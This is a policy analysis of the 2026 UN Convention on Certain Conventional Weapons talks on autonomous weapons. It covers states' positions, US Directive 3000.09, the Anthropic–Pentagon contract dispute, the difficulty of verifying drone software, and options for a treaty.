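In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on the subject. According to an ICRC statement reported by A News, 163 states used the resolution to call for negotiating an instrument. That went further than the Assembly's 2025 resolution, which asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". But Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and at least 35 of the 163 states must be outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties.

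The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prohibit or limit autonomous weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters.

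They didn't get them. Early on Saturday 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding, according to an Associated Press report on WFTV. A group of governmental experts will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the replacement as "develop". (The two English words probably translate the same French one.)

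Press reports agree that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, but they divide the blame differently. Reuters also lists Israel as an opponent. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying the Guardian, says Russia actively obstructed tougher limits by dragging out the talks, but says only that the United States did not support binding rules. In the Associated Press report, advocacy groups also blame the obstruction largely on Russia. Russia seems to have done most of the delaying. Because the talks required consensus, though, American opposition alone would have been enough to block a treaty mandate.

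Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open". She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a legal advocacy group, accused governments of "pushing the can down the road".

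The 2026 mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just elements of one, and they have a deadline. But it is much closer to the United States' September request for more time and "almost certainly a multi-year mandate" than to what Brazil, Austria and Ireland wanted. The experts' recommendation on legal force will also need consensus, so the governments that prevented a treaty mandate in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

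### What the main governments want

Russia's delegate said in September that international law already applies fully to weapons with artificial intelligence and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how people control them. If the Ukrainian reconstruction is right, Russia had been flying self-targeting drones at Zaporizhzhia for about four months by then.

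The United States is more open to further work. It wants experts to explain in more detail how existing law applies, possibly in separate legal and technical subgroups, and it wants states to share information voluntarily about their practice. Sharing could help armies copy each other's better methods of setting boundaries and time limits for search drones. This approach would also leave the United States free to develop the weapons in the meantime, and its critics think that is its aim.

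China's position is less clear. Its delegation supported new rules for emerging technologies "within the Convention" and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by learning. Few if any real drones fit the whole description. A Molniya without an antenna is impossible to stop, for example, but there is no evidence that it learns from experience. China could therefore support this ban without giving up any kind of drone used so far.

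Israel said only that the CCW was the right forum and that the September text did not prejudge what should follow.

Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua. It officially requires people to confirm targets, so it would be promising something it already claims to do. Its position is still surprising, because it needs its drones to survive jamming and its defence minister has described tests of a fully autonomous drone in Crimea. Protocols bind only the states that accept them, so Ukraine risks keeping to a rule that Russia has declined to accept.

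Supporters of a treaty want it for practical reasons. Austria fears that without one, a "myriad of national approaches" will undermine existing law. New Zealand wants common standards that will last. Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn argues for acting before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office also worries that armed groups and criminal organisations will get autonomous weapons that target people.

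Singapore made the best practical objection to a premature treaty. It also hopes for binding rules, but points out that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. The Philippines' delegate had just said that the great military powers shouldn't dominate discussion of an issue that concerns everybody. Both are right, which is much of the reason the talks have taken so long.

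### Washington's own rule

The United States has a domestic rule, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires "appropriate" human judgment, and three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before an armed service fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

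The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a person has selected, from the senior reviews. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against saturation attacks, supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against objects, and autonomous systems that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Forty drones would therefore need the reviews if they were sent to find bombers, but not if they were locked onto bombers a person had selected.

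The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. But it is stricter than the text agreed in Geneva in one respect, because it requires a new review for a variant of an approved weapon if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings have changed substantially. The United States therefore already follows a version of the rule on modified systems that the CCW group could not agree on.

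A dispute with a supplier tested how much these policies restrain the Pentagon. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" clauses into its AI contracts. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, refused to give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI models were not reliable enough to run them.

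The Pentagon replied that it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, and that a company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation.

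OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The agreement bars the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control", and cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. This restriction may exclude very little, because the directive calls for human judgment but does not require a person to approve every strike.

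Even a strict contract would have had little effect on the drones in this war. Russia didn't need permission from an American AI company to write the recognition software for its Molniyas. A supplier's refusal matters more for the large models that armies use to plan raids or sort intelligence.

### Could anyone check?

Britain's Defence Investment Plan promises to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms". Robert Tollast, writing for RUSI, explains that with present technology this mostly means one operator directing several machines, and that Britain has reason to want this because its army has only several hundred trained drone operators. He recommends buying aircraft that the army can keep improving with new software for years. This suits a buyer who worries that drones will soon be obsolete, but it would make a treaty inspector's job very difficult.

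Inspectors under other arms-control agreements can count missiles or take samples at a chemical plant. If they visited a British or Russian depot with 1,000 identical drones, they might approve software that requires an operator to mark each target. The next day, a technician could load a version that searches for targets by itself, and the drones would look the same. To detect the change, inspectors would need regular access to the software, but Turkey has stated on the record that the September text must not require anyone to share source code or training data.

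A definition based on capability helps a little because it could cover a drone whose search mode is installed but switched off. It is less clear whether the definition covers a drone that needs only a software update to gain that mode. Including such drones might bring nearly every drone with a camera and a good processor under the definition, but excluding them would let a state store the forbidden software and install it when a war started.

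A rule about hardware would be easier to enforce. Governments could require every drone with target-recognition software to carry a radio receiver and to attack only with permission that expires. Investigators could then treat wreckage with the software but no antenna as evidence of a violation. The Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia would have broken this rule. But an antenna proves only that a drone could have received a message, and armies would have a strong reason to resist the rule because jamming could block the permission signal.

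Inspectors could also check the records of attacks. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a record of each engagement and give a treaty organisation a cryptographic fingerprint that doesn't reveal the record's contents. If someone later questioned a strike, inspectors could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered the record, but not that the original record was truthful. This would work better for drones with a communications link than for those that destroy their own memory on impact.

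Breaches of rules on use would leave the most evidence. If a treaty banned autonomous attacks on people or inside towns, investigators could use satellite images and witnesses to establish what a drone hit and where, though not always whether software chose the target. A promise about what software will do under given conditions is almost impossible to check from outside.

A rule can be useful even when compliance is hard to verify. The duty to take precautions in attack has no inspectors, yet military lawyers apply it every day. The CCW itself has no inspectorate. But such rules depend on armies that want to comply and keep good records. The September text no longer includes the references to traceability and the review of modified systems, which would have helped most.

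### Two tiers, voluntary rules or a treaty elsewhere

Most supporters favour a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France and Spain see this structure in the September text, but its first tier adds little because it covers weapons that cannot comply with existing law, which are already illegal to use. The July draft went further, and an ICRC working paper (2026) singled out one of its prohibitions on use for support. Banning unpredictable weapons and those that target people, as the ICRC wants, would strengthen the first tier. The second tier could then limit an attack's area, duration and number of drones. For saturation attacks, the limit on numbers would probably be the most useful, but it has received the least attention.

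Voluntary rules are quicker to adopt. More than 50 states have endorsed a 2023 American-led declaration on responsible military AI, though Russia and China have not. India wants states to use the CCW to compare how they apply the agreed principles, and Norway would combine binding prohibitions with guidelines. Guidelines can go into technical detail and change as the technology does. But states can ignore them without penalty, which is a serious weakness in a war where each side copies the other's drones.

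Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, without the states that object. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Although the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, both treaties made the weapons less respectable. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had all left the mine treaty by early 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. A ban on self-targeting drones would face the same pressure, because the countries under most threat would have the strongest reasons to leave.

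Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive. South Africa, which supports negotiations, also warned against moving them elsewhere, because the CCW brings together states with very different armies and interests. An outside treaty would be clearer than anything Russia accepted in Geneva, but it might bind mainly states that would not have launched attacks with hundreds of autonomous drones anyway.

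Panama has suggested using Article 8 of the Convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough, since a majority of 128 is 65. But CCW conferences also adopt protocols by consensus, so although the majority could force Russia and the United States to discuss a treaty, either country could still block it.
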